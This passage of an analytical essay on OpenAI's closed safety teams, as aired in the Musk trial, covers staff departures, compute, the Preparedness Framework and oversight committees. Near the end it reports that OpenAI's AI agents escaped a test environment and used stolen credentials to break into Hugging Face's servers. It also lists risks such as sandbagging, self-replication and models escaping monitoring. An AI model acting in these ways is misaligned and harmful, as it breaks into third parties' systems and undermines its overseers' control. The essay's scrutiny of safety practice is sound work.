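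Murati blamed the directors' process and pressed them for a fuller justification. Both women may be right. The directors relied on evidence from someone who would not defend their decision in public, and without that evidence they gave the staff one vague sentence. Employees who knew only that sentence had little reason to risk the company's survival.

Toner said no single action led the board to dismiss Altman, so the dismissal cannot be attributed to a safety review alone. Field lists several alleged lies or omissions, including some about safety processes, Altman's ownership of OpenAI's startup fund and the release of ChatGPT. AGI also concerned the directors, according to a text Murati sent Altman during the crisis. She wrote that they didn't care if everyone quit and did not want his "hand on agi".

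### Murati's complaint about management

Murati gave Musk's lawyers their clearest example of Altman mishandling a safety rule, but she described her criticism of him as "completely management related". She said she had a very hard job in a complex organization and wanted him to lead clearly without undermining her. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her main concern as "Sam saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She still wanted him to remain chief executive.

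Her complaints predated 2026. In a document dated 30 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, she listed problems with Altman's management, and she apparently gave him the list. She wrote that constant panic about projects and people was causing "chaos and churn". She thought OpenAI talked about focus but tried to do everything quickly because it was repeatedly pressured to change priorities. She also wrote that the company's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman did not mind how the company reached it.

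Although this last complaint sounds like Campbell's, Murati made it for nearly the opposite reason. She also objected that Altman and the other executives disagreed about how important the applied AI team was, and that doing what users wanted was "not in the DNA of OpenAI". She wanted the company to take its products more seriously and run them better, whereas Campbell thought products had crowded out research. Musk's lawyers could use both women's complaints against Altman, but could not easily combine them into one account of what had gone wrong.

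Management and safety overlap more than her distinction suggests. If executives hear different things about whether a model needs a safety review, that is bad management, and it could one day let a dangerous model through. GPT-4 Turbo got its review because Murati happened to check. But this can also happen at a company that cares about safety as much as it ever did. Her testimony is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders could not rely on what Altman told them, but much weaker evidence that he had stopped valuing safety.

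Murati testified that after Altman came back, he still put off controversial decisions or never made them, and still told people what they wanted to hear. She left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, so she has a commercial interest in seeing OpenAI embarrassed. But her 2022 document shows that she held these views long before she became a competitor.

### The change of directors

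D'Angelo, who had signed Altman's termination, stayed on the board, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Both had far more experience running large institutions than the directors they replaced, but neither had made a career in AI safety. Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, and Sutskever was leading Superalignment when he voted to remove Altman. Campbell's remark that the new directors lacked the same kind of safety experience was therefore accurate when they took over.

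Zilis told the jury she was most concerned that the firm OpenAI hired to investigate Altman's dismissal had not, in her view, told the public what really happened. Employees such as Campbell had signed the letter calling for his return without seeing the memo, the screenshots or Murati's list of complaints. Most of them did not learn what the directors had known until the lawsuit made the evidence public.

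## Whether commercial growth explains the loss of the teams

Campbell told the jury that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined and that people commonly talked about AGI and safety. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) quotes her as saying, "Over time it became more like a product-focused organization." The teams then closed, and Musk's lawyers wanted jurors to conclude that the shift toward products was the cause. But in those years OpenAI also dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, lost most of its founders and doubled its staff in under a year, and any of these could have led to the closures.

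### How fast OpenAI grew

When Campbell arrived in mid-2021, OpenAI mostly sold its models to software developers. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gave it a mass market. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* puts the staff at roughly 770 when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. The New York Times' *OpenAI, still haunted by its chaotic past, is trying to grow up* (2024) reports that the company had more than 1,700 employees by September 2024, and that 80% of them had started after ChatGPT came out. That leaves about 340 who had joined before the release.

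Revenue rose about as steeply. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* gives $2 billion for 2023 and $20 billion for 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, puts revenue for 2024 at around $3.7 billion. The latest staff figure is from March, when Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to grow to about 8,000 people that year.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 or later |
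|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2 billion | about $3.7 billion | about $20 billion (2025) |
| Computing capacity at the end of the year | 0.2 gigawatts | 0.6 gigawatts | 1.9 gigawatts (2025) |
| Staff | about 770 (November) | more than 1,700 (September) | about 4,500 (March 2026) |

At first, OpenAI got far more money from investors than from customers. Microsoft committed $13 billion, most of it in 2023, and OpenAI had raised another $6.6 billion by the time it disbanded its AGI Readiness team.

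The dates fit Campbell's account fairly well. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023*, by Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati, reports that Altman told staff in June 2024 that annualized revenue had more than doubled in about six months. Superalignment closed during that period. But OpenAI had also created the team during the boom, seven months after ChatGPT came out. Growth may have helped fund the team before making it inconvenient, so a causal explanation has to show how growth led to the team's closure.

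### Compute, hiring, deadlines and publishing

If products took compute away from research, the shift should be visible in OpenAI's spending. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024, the year both teams closed, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training and $1.8 billion on compute for serving its products, so nearly three quarters of the total went to research and training. The estimate draws on documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, which included projections for the last quarter, and it leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

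The balance later shifted, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that the two uses took roughly equal shares of compute in 2025. Research still got more compute than before because the total had grown so much. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, so research's half would be more than $8 billion.

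Serving customers therefore did not leave research as a whole short of chips. Superalignment probably competed for them mainly with colleagues working on the next model. Future sales can justify giving chips to a team that makes models more capable, but a team studying supervision can cite only a danger that may be years away. This is still commercial pressure, though a research laboratory with no customers could also favor the next model if its leaders cared mostly about capability. Leike's complaint that his team struggled for compute is consistent with either explanation.

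More recent accounts suggest the contest continued. OpenAI's researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), which quotes a complaint that for people outside the central teams "it becomes increasingly political". Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this description and said that long-term, foundational research took the majority of OpenAI's compute and investment. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's even split for 2025 unless Chen counted much of the work on new products as foundational. He gave no separate share for safety.

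Competition for compute could explain the end of Superalignment. It can't explain the end of AGI Readiness, which used hardly any.

Hiring could have affected both teams. Goldman (2024) wrote in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* that employees hired after ChatGPT's release often came from product, sales and marketing, whereas many earlier ones had come from AI research or the safety community. If a company kept all 30 of its long-term safety researchers while growing from 770 to 1,700 employees, their share of the staff would fall from about 4% to less than 2%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, told Fortune that the majority's opinions and the staff's incentives shape which views seem reasonable inside a company.

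This matches Campbell's memory of what people used to talk about, but there is little evidence that it caused either team to close. Executives, not new salespeople, decide which research groups survive, and in 2024 they also hired safety researchers and Joaquin Candela, who had worked on reducing the risks of AI at Facebook. At most, commercial hiring left the teams with fewer allies when executives decided their future.

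Release deadlines are the best-documented way that products constrained safety work. Three people told the Washington Post, in a report carried by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush their tests of GPT-4o for a May 2024 launch. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and the testers compressed the work into one week.

A member of the Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, gave a milder account. He said a week was enough to finish the tests, though he conceded that the schedule had been "squeezed". In April, he had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that his team had already tested. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

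City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, citing the Financial Times, reports that a year later testers again had only days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. Automated tests, which OpenAI said it was using, can save time without missing anything, so the difference in time exaggerates how much testing was lost. But GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and much of its testing must have happened before OpenAI knew that ChatGPT would be a hit. Musk's side could have used this contrast, because the history of the joint review board with Microsoft showed no earlier period of better conduct.

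The deadline pressure, however, affected people who tested products, which was not the main job of either team Campbell testified about. The Preparedness team, which did test them, survived 2024. No launch depended on the teams that closed. Deadlines might have hurt those teams indirectly by making urgent work look more valuable than long-term work, but nobody has documented this.

Limits on publishing affected AGI Readiness, and Brundage gave them as one of his reasons for leaving. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what could be published. Growth plausibly caused these limits, because a statement that would go unnoticed from a small laboratory can embarrass a famous company in front of customers, investors and legislators.

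The publication counts are less clear. OpenAI's public AI research fell by 11% between 2020 and 2023, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, but its output on AI safety rose. There were only about 20 safety papers, so a few more or fewer would change the trend, and the count stops before the year in which Kokotajlo and Brundage left. It also leaves out papers that staff gave up on writing. The two men's testimony is better evidence of those than the totals are, though both had already decided to leave when they gave it.

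### How many safety researchers left

In August 2024, Kokotajlo gave the best-known figure for the losses. He said about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. Headlines reported the loss, about 47%, as "nearly half." He did not think the researchers had coordinated their departures. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said.

He counted only people who worked on keeping a future AGI from causing a catastrophe, not those who worked on the safety of current products. Goldman had reported in May that many dozens of employees still worked on AI safety of some kind. His count also predates the end of AGI Readiness, so it can't include the departures of Brundage and Campbell.

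Kokotajlo's figure for the number who left is credible. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Fortune named eight people who had recently left: John Schulman, Todor Markov, Jeffrey Wu, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Steven Bills, Jonathan Uesato and Yuri Burda. Sherwood News adds William Saunders, the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe and Kokotajlo himself, who had all left by the end of April. That makes 13 people, one short of his total, if he counted them all.

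The starting figure of 30 is less reliable. Superalignment alone reportedly still had about 25 members when Leike resigned, and several researchers had already left it. Kokotajlo must therefore have excluded most policy staff or used a narrow definition of technical staff. He had also been gone from OpenAI for four months when he gave the figure, and he had quit because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. OpenAI's spokesperson told Fortune that the company was proud of its safety record, but did not offer a different count.

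Whether 47% is high depends on how many other people left. Sherwood News had a data company, Live Data Technologies, look for job changes among the 702 people named on a published version of the letter calling for Altman's return. By September 2024, 41 of them, or 6%, had left.

The comparison supports Kokotajlo's point even after generous corrections. Public job records miss people who haven't updated their profiles, and employees who signed a letter backing Altman were probably happier than those who refused. If the records caught only a third of the departures, the rate among signatories would be about 18%. Even if OpenAI had 40 AGI safety researchers and lost only 12, that group would have lost 30%.

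Senior people left other departments too. *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Murati, McGrew and the research vice president Barret Zoph announced their departures on the same day in September 2024, and that Altman called the departures amicable. Most ordinary staff stayed, however, unlike the long-term safety researchers.

The departing employees' next jobs complicate Campbell's explanation. Leike, Schulman, Bills, Kirchner and Markov all joined Anthropic, which also sells AI products and competes with OpenAI for customers. If they had wanted to avoid commercial work altogether, they would have chosen universities or charities. They may have thought Anthropic handled commercial pressures better, or they may have wanted to work together somewhere with the necessary computing power. Schulman said he left because he wanted to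 return to hands-on technical work.

### The split, the missing leaders and the reorganizations

Many of the departures could instead have resulted from the fight over Altman. If so, the people who left should mostly be those who had opposed him, and the trouble should have started in November 2023 and died down once they were gone.

Events in the first half of 2024 fit this explanation well. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had split from many of the employees who questioned Altman. Sutskever never came back to work, and Superalignment's shortage of compute reportedly got worse. Kokotajlo said the removal of directors focused on AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal".

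But he had begun to worry before then. Schulman, Bills and Campbell had all signed the letter for Altman's return, so several of the people OpenAI lost had not sided against him. An older dispute looks very similar. In 2019 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands before a deal with Microsoft. The top demand was that OpenAI keep its promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that got close to AGI first. Amodei then found that the contract let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled, in reporting by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Altman says he doesn't remember the confrontation that followed. Amodei and other researchers later left to found Anthropic, before ChatGPT existed.

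The trouble continued after Altman's opponents had left. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI said the three had broken rules on sensitive information, while Balesni believed it had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI gave few details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, a boardroom vote three years earlier is a poor explanation for the firings.

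Alternatively, the teams may have closed because they depended too heavily on particular people. If so, a team would close when its leader left, whatever the company's revenue. AGI Readiness ended when Brundage left, and Superalignment ended the same week that Sutskever and Leike left, although OpenAI said it had begun to absorb that team earlier.

Preparedness is a useful test because it also lost its leader in 2024. The New York Times reported that Aleksander Madry moved to other research after a disagreement about how his team should fit into the organization. The team carried on without him. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July 2026 to streamline the company before selling shares to the public. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denies disbanding it. The head of safety systems also changed in 2024, when Johannes Heidecke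 took over from Lilian Weng.

So OpenAI could keep a safety group going without its founder, at least when the group's work fed into releases. Nobody succeeded Brundage as head of AGI Readiness. Schulman took over Superalignment's work, but as part of a group that also studied near-term risks, and he left within three months. A leader's departure explains when a team was vulnerable, but OpenAI still chose whether to replace that leader, and it seems to have been more willing to do so when it needed the team's work to ship products.

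OpenAI described the changes as ordinary reorganization. "You have to make trade-off decisions all the time," Jason Kwon told the New York Times, and a company that doubles in size has to redraw its teams. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, considered the case for placing Superalignment's researchers within the main research arm instead of keeping them "cloistered", though he accepted that critics had good reason to be skeptical. If OpenAI's explanation is right, most of the staff should have stayed and continued their work under new managers.

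Some staff moved to other teams at OpenAI. Kokotajlo said that a number of former Superalignment researchers had joined teams where they could pursue similar projects, and AGI Readiness's economists moved to a new chief economist. But about half of AGI Readiness left, by Campbell's account, as did nearly half of the AGI safety researchers, by Kokotajlo's. People don't usually resign in such numbers because their manager has changed. OpenAI has also kept reorganizing its safety teams. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, the company put them under a research vice president in July 2026 as Heidecke left, the second such merger in under two years. Repeated mergers could mean that the company has not found a structure that works, or that safety staff lack the standing to keep one.

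These explanations largely overlap. The most likely account of Superalignment's end is that the crisis removed Sutskever, the only member who could reliably get chips for the team, while OpenAI was putting more and more chips into its next models. Without him, the team lost the competition for chips, Leike quit, and OpenAI spread the remaining staff across the company. Slower growth alone might have saved the team, as might Sutskever's staying, although one source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

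As OpenAI succeeded, its publications became sensitive, and it hired senior people who took over parts of the AGI Readiness team's subject. Brundage found the limits on publishing too tight and left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Growth probably contributed to both closures through different pressures, but someone at OpenAI still had to decide that neither team was worth rebuilding. Campbell was not in a position to see those decisions.

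### Whether safety research needs a business to pay for it

OpenAI can accept that growth had drawbacks and still argue that without it there would have been no serious safety research to lose. In this argument, the most dangerous behavior will appear in the most capable models, so researchers need such models to study. Training them costs billions, which donors won't give, so a laboratory needs investors, who want products that sell. OpenAI describes the result as a cycle in which better models bring in customers, whose payments fund more compute and research. The founders had accepted much of this reasoning by 2017, and OPB reports that they also wanted a for-profit to attract talent.

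The costs support the argument. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion on compute in 2024, more than 150 times Musk's total donations to it and almost twice its revenue that year. Even a very successful product could not cover that expense without investors. Campbell acknowledged on cross-examination that OpenAI probably needed significant funding.

The claim that safety researchers need the leading models is harder to assess. A university could have paid for Anthropic's $18,000 weak-to-strong experiment, but one of the experiment's best methods made no clear difference on a full-scale commercial model. Researchers without access to the leading models may not discover that a technique that works well on cheaper models fails on those. They don't have to own the models to get access, since OpenAI offered Brundage early use of its models after he left, but the owner then decides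 who gets it.

The former employees objected to what the money was for, and mostly did not dispute that AI research needed it. Saunders said he still feared that OpenAI and its competitors lacked an adequate plan for the risks of the systems "they are raising billions of dollars to build". Kokotajlo remembered a plan from 2022, under which companies would study the long-term risks of AGI, commit to acting when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and offer the results as a template for laws. He called OpenAI's opposition to a California safety bill, SB 1047, "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan. He also thought that each competing company had an incentive to conclude that humanity would be better off if it won the race.

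OpenAI's growth makes their reply stronger. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a standard AI processor, at the end of 2023. If OpenAI had permanently set aside a fifth of them, about 21,000, for superintelligence alignment, they would have made up about 5% of its capacity at the end of 2024 and just over 1% at the end of 2025, when it had 1.7 million. The July 2023 pledge probably required less, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by then.

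The commercial argument can therefore explain why OpenAI sold products and courted Microsoft, but not why the Superalignment team didn't get what it was promised. Revenue from the products made that promise easier to afford. The argument explains the disbanding of AGI Readiness even less well, because that team cost little and had more to study as OpenAI grew more powerful.

### Anthropic and xAI

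Anthropic's example suggests that commercial growth does not reliably destroy long-term safety teams. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly two thirds of OpenAI's total, and it was selling to many of the same businesses. Yet in April 2026 it published alignment research that Leike had worked on, continuing a line of work he had begun at OpenAI.

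Anthropic has also turned down business on principle. The Pentagon blacklisted it after it sought to restrict the use of its AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while competitors accepted terms allowing any lawful use. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* recounts this but concludes that at both OpenAI and Anthropic the founding principles are giving way to a race for market share. Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* (2026) reports that safety researchers publicly resigned from both companies within the same week in February 2026. Anthropic's staff evidently feel some of the same strain, though a week of resignations can't show whether they leave at a rate close to the one Kokotajlo described.

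Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety and hired people who shared their concern, so they may have been unusually willing to pay for research that brings in no revenue. Anthropic's example shows that a growing AI business can keep such work going for years, but OpenAI's leaders had different priorities and might have found it harder.

Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, has made much worse accusations than Campbell's. Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a supposedly safer alternative to OpenAI. Kim, now president of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, sued the company in June 2026, saying it fired him in September 2025 just before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on AI safety. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports Kim's claim that Musk expected proper safety testing but Kim's supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored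 those instructions. These are one side's allegations, and xAI did not immediately comment.

If Kim is right, a laboratory that had about a third of OpenAI's compute and did not begin as a charity neglected safety within two years of its founding. Its chief executive had warned about AI for a decade and, by Kim's account, wanted the tests done. That would suggest that neglect of safety depends more on the priorities of the managers who run a laboratory from day to day than on how much it sells.

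## What OpenAI put in the teams' place

Zico Kolter answered Campbell for OpenAI on 12 May, five days after she testified. He told the jury that about 200 people at the company worked on safety. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), he described a safety systems team that worked on guardrails and evaluations, and a preparedness team that dealt with the company's framework for severe risks. An alignment team helped train models to fit human values. A model policy team wrote the "model spec", which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, and other teams handled investigations. Asked about AGI Readiness and Superalignment, Kolter said other teams were doing some of their research.

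In Field's account of the testimony, Kolter conceded part of Campbell's case by claiming only that "some" of the research had survived, and he did not explain which parts had lapsed.

He also testified that the committee he chairs had twice "formally requested a delay of models". This is evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever managers bring it. But Field's post doesn't identify the models or give the length of the delays, and a week's delay is very different from a six-month one. The committee may have requested only two delays because the models it received were well tested.

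### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, well before its models came close to the dangers the framework covers, and rewrote it in April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new one.

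| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
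| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

Before OpenAI releases a model that reaches High for biology or cybersecurity, it must have safeguards against misuse, such as ways to stop customers from getting help with an attack. It must also secure the model during development. For cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against the model's misbehavior before staff use the model on a large scale. A model that reaches High for self-improvement requires only security controls.

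Once a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that in April 2025 the company had not decided what those safeguards would be. OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified them, which left the company itself to decide what would allow development to resume.

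*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported that the company might change its requirements if a rival released high-risk AI. This is partly reasonable, because holding back a model protects few people if criminals can already use an equally dangerous one. But it also means that the least careful laboratory could lead OpenAI to lower its standards when competition is most intense.

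OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five conditions. The capability must have a plausible way to cause harm, the harm must be severe, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must also have been impossible to cause with older tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Concentration of power, the concern of Campbell's team, meets these conditions poorly. No test of a model measures it, and a few companies could gain lasting political control without killing anyone or destroying any property. OpenAI could therefore follow its framework perfectly and still do nothing about concentration of power.

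Superalignment's subject fits much better. Besides the three tracked capabilities, OpenAI studies five others that it does not yet consider ready for firm thresholds. One is help with nuclear and radiological weapons. The other four are acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately doing badly on tests, surviving and spreading without permission, and undermining safeguards. These four are close to what Leike and Sutskever worried about in 2023. However, Superalignment's job was to find a way to stop models from deceiving their overseers, and a test that shows a model can deceive them does not provide one.

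Manipulation, which the Policy team's MakeMeSay test measured, appears on neither list.

### The Safety and Security Committee

Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, recommends safeguards, and executives accept or reject its recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, oversees the executives' decisions. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes management as making the final decision. CNMO's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) reports that the committee has the final say on releasing new models. These descriptions can both be right, because executives decide whether the safeguards are good enough and the committee can still stop the release.

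The board set up the committee in late May 2024, less than two weeks after news broke that OpenAI had closed Superalignment. Altman was one of its first members but left that September. Kolter became chair, and the other members then included Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive.

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted OpenAI's reorganization on terms that included the committee's powers. The committee, which stayed with the nonprofit, can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would permit it. The attorneys general also required the directors of the for-profit Group to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security questions.

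These improve on the earlier Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with Microsoft that may not have had a veto. They do less to protect long-term research, because a veto over releases does not keep a research team open. The rule about the mission binds directors, but managers usually decide who gets chips and which team survives.

The committee's independence was also limited at first, because every member except Kolter sat on the board of the company whose releases the committee could halt.

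Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before OpenAI's deadline for adding a second director who serves only the Foundation. His appointment meets that deadline if he has no seat on the Group's board. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback while at OpenAI. According to CNMO, he left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether a model might threaten its developers. His appointment largely addresses Campbell's complaint that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. The board now has at least two directors who have made a career in AI safety.

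In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He did not intend his decision to join the board as an endorsement or a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He asked outsiders to judge the company by behavior and results they could verify.

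The committee has so far disclosed little that outsiders can verify. CNMO reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's security incidents and that OpenAI did not answer questions about his position. Kolter's testimony about the two delays remains the best public evidence of how the committee uses its powers.

### Mission Alignment and the chief futurist

The Mission Alignment team was a more direct successor to AGI Readiness than any of these bodies. On 25 September 2024, four weeks before Brundage announced his resignation, Altman announced that Joshua Achiam would lead the new team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. When Brundage left, he was arranging to hand some of his projects to Achiam.

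OpenAI closed the team in early 2026, after less than a year and a half, and moved its seven employees to other teams. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist". Ropek (2026) reported on 11 February in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* that OpenAI had confirmed the closure.

Platformer describes the team as a small group concerned with the mission. That fits the projects Brundage was handing over better than Ropek's account, in which the team's job was to make sure that OpenAI's systems were "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Ropek's wording sounds like technical alignment research. Kolter still listed an alignment team in May, three months after this one closed, so the closure doesn't appear to have been a repeat of Superalignment's.

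By the time Campbell testified, OpenAI had also closed the team that took over some of her own team's work. This strengthens her account more than anything in the coverage of her testimony. An executive's assurance that a policy team's work will continue on another team is plausible the first time, but less credible after that other team has closed too. In both cases, OpenAI said it was moving staff to other teams.

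Achiam's new job still covered some of the same subject matter. He told the jury that he tries to think about the side effects of AI, including those on society, the economy, and national and international security. He called this "my best attempt to have us fulfill the mission of OpenAI". He began at OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and worked on safety research.

The job Achiam described covers much of what Brundage meant by the world's readiness, but it covers OpenAI's own readiness less clearly. Brundage advised executives and directors on where the company fell short, and a futurist can do Achiam's job without ever telling them that. OpenAI also moved from a team of several people, whose work someone had to plan and pay for, to a role built around one person. If Achiam turned to something else, OpenAI would have to decide again whether it wanted the work done.

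### Who does the work now

The table lists the two teams' functions separately to test Kolter's use of "some." "None named" means that OpenAI has not publicly given the job to anyone, though individual employees may still be doing it.

| Function | Original team | Present owner |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to behave well when people can't easily judge their work | Superalignment | The alignment team, at least in part |
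| Searching automatically for bad behavior and for warning signs inside a model | Superalignment | Safety, security and research staff, who run a monitoring system that OpenAI expanded in August 2026 |
| Building an automated alignment researcher | Superalignment | None named |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | AGI Readiness and its predecessors | Research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement |
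| Making AI agents safe | AGI Readiness and other policy staff | The Agent Safety team |
| Studying AI's economic effects | AGI Readiness | The chief economist's group, from October 2024 |
| Studying AI's effects on society and security | AGI Readiness | The chief futurist |
| Studying concentrations of power | AGI Readiness | None named |
| Advising the board on whether OpenAI as a whole is ready for AGI | AGI Readiness | None named |

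OpenAI has kept the work that engineers can build into a model or test on one. Most of the work that might lead someone to tell the company to change its strategy has no named owner. The automated alignment researcher is an exception to this pattern, because it is a technical project that also has no named owner. OpenAI is trying to automate AI research in general, though, so some of its staff may well be applying the results to alignment.

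The Safety and Security Committee could in principle assess OpenAI's overall readiness. However, its members are directors with other jobs, so somebody on the staff has to write a readiness report for them to weigh.

The OpenAI Foundation might address concentrations of power. It has the money, and Brundage thought outsiders were better placed to do some policy research. But Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Steven Molo, who was arguing Musk's case, told jurors in his closing argument that the Foundation had hired employees only a month before the trial. He added that it mostly made grants and did little AI research. Grants can pay for good research, but the recipients will not see OpenAI's plans.

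The row on dangerous capabilities is the most disputed, because OpenAI denies the Financial Times' report that it disbanded its Preparedness team. The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest, mainly over whether specialists who share a manager are still a team. A spokesperson told Constantin that research leaders for each kind of capability all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had also reported that senior staff in existing teams were now in charge of separate subjects. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

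That may matter because the worst risks can combine several capabilities. OpenAI warns in its own framework that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to work alone for long periods might escape the systems that confine and monitor it, and that the company could then lose track of every other risk. A cybersecurity specialist and an expert on autonomy could each miss this. Constantin argues that no single team now considers all the risks together. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group might do so, if they have the time.

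When Heidecke left in July, an executive in charge of both research and safety was to take over his role, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. This could help safety researchers, since their boss would also have a say over the chips they need. But the same person must now settle disputes between a safety team that wants more time and a research team that wants to move on. Previously, a head of safety could have taken such a dispute to someone else.

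### What 200 people can and can't show

Kolter's 200 would be roughly 4% of OpenAI's staff in March 2026, which was about 4,500. Kokotajlo's figure of 30 AGI safety researchers is also about 4% of the staff OpenAI had in late 2023. The matching percentages don't by themselves show that long-term safety work kept its share.

The two figures count different people. Kokotajlo left out everyone who worked on the safety of current products. Kolter included people who write rules for models, build guardrails and carry out investigations. His total of 200 could include 15 people doing the kind of work Kokotajlo had in mind, half as many as before, or 60, twice as many.

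OpenAI also uses "safety" broadly in its publications. In autumn 2026 its *Safety* page listed a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, an update on violence prevention, and new protections for teenagers. A company with hundreds of millions of users should do all three, but only the first has much to do with the problem Superalignment existed to solve.

Compute would be a better measure than headcount, as it was in 2024, because a researcher who has an idea about supervising stronger models but no chips to test it on still counts as one of the 200. It would also help to know how many of the 200 are allowed to spend a year on a question that no release depends on. Kolter's testimony, as Lopatto and Field reported it, covers neither.

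The number could also understate OpenAI's effort. AI agents can now carry out some alignment experiments largely on their own, as Anthropic showed in April 2026, so a small group with plenty of compute may achieve more than Superalignment did with 25 people. By the summer of 2026, it had also become difficult to separate long-term safety work from everyday safety work.

### Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face

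In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. According to Chan, they used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. Superalignment had expected a similar failure from much more capable systems. Because the incident involved a model that OpenAI had not released, a committee best known for its power to stop releases could not have used that power to prevent it.

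On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that another unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, while earlier models had reached only High.

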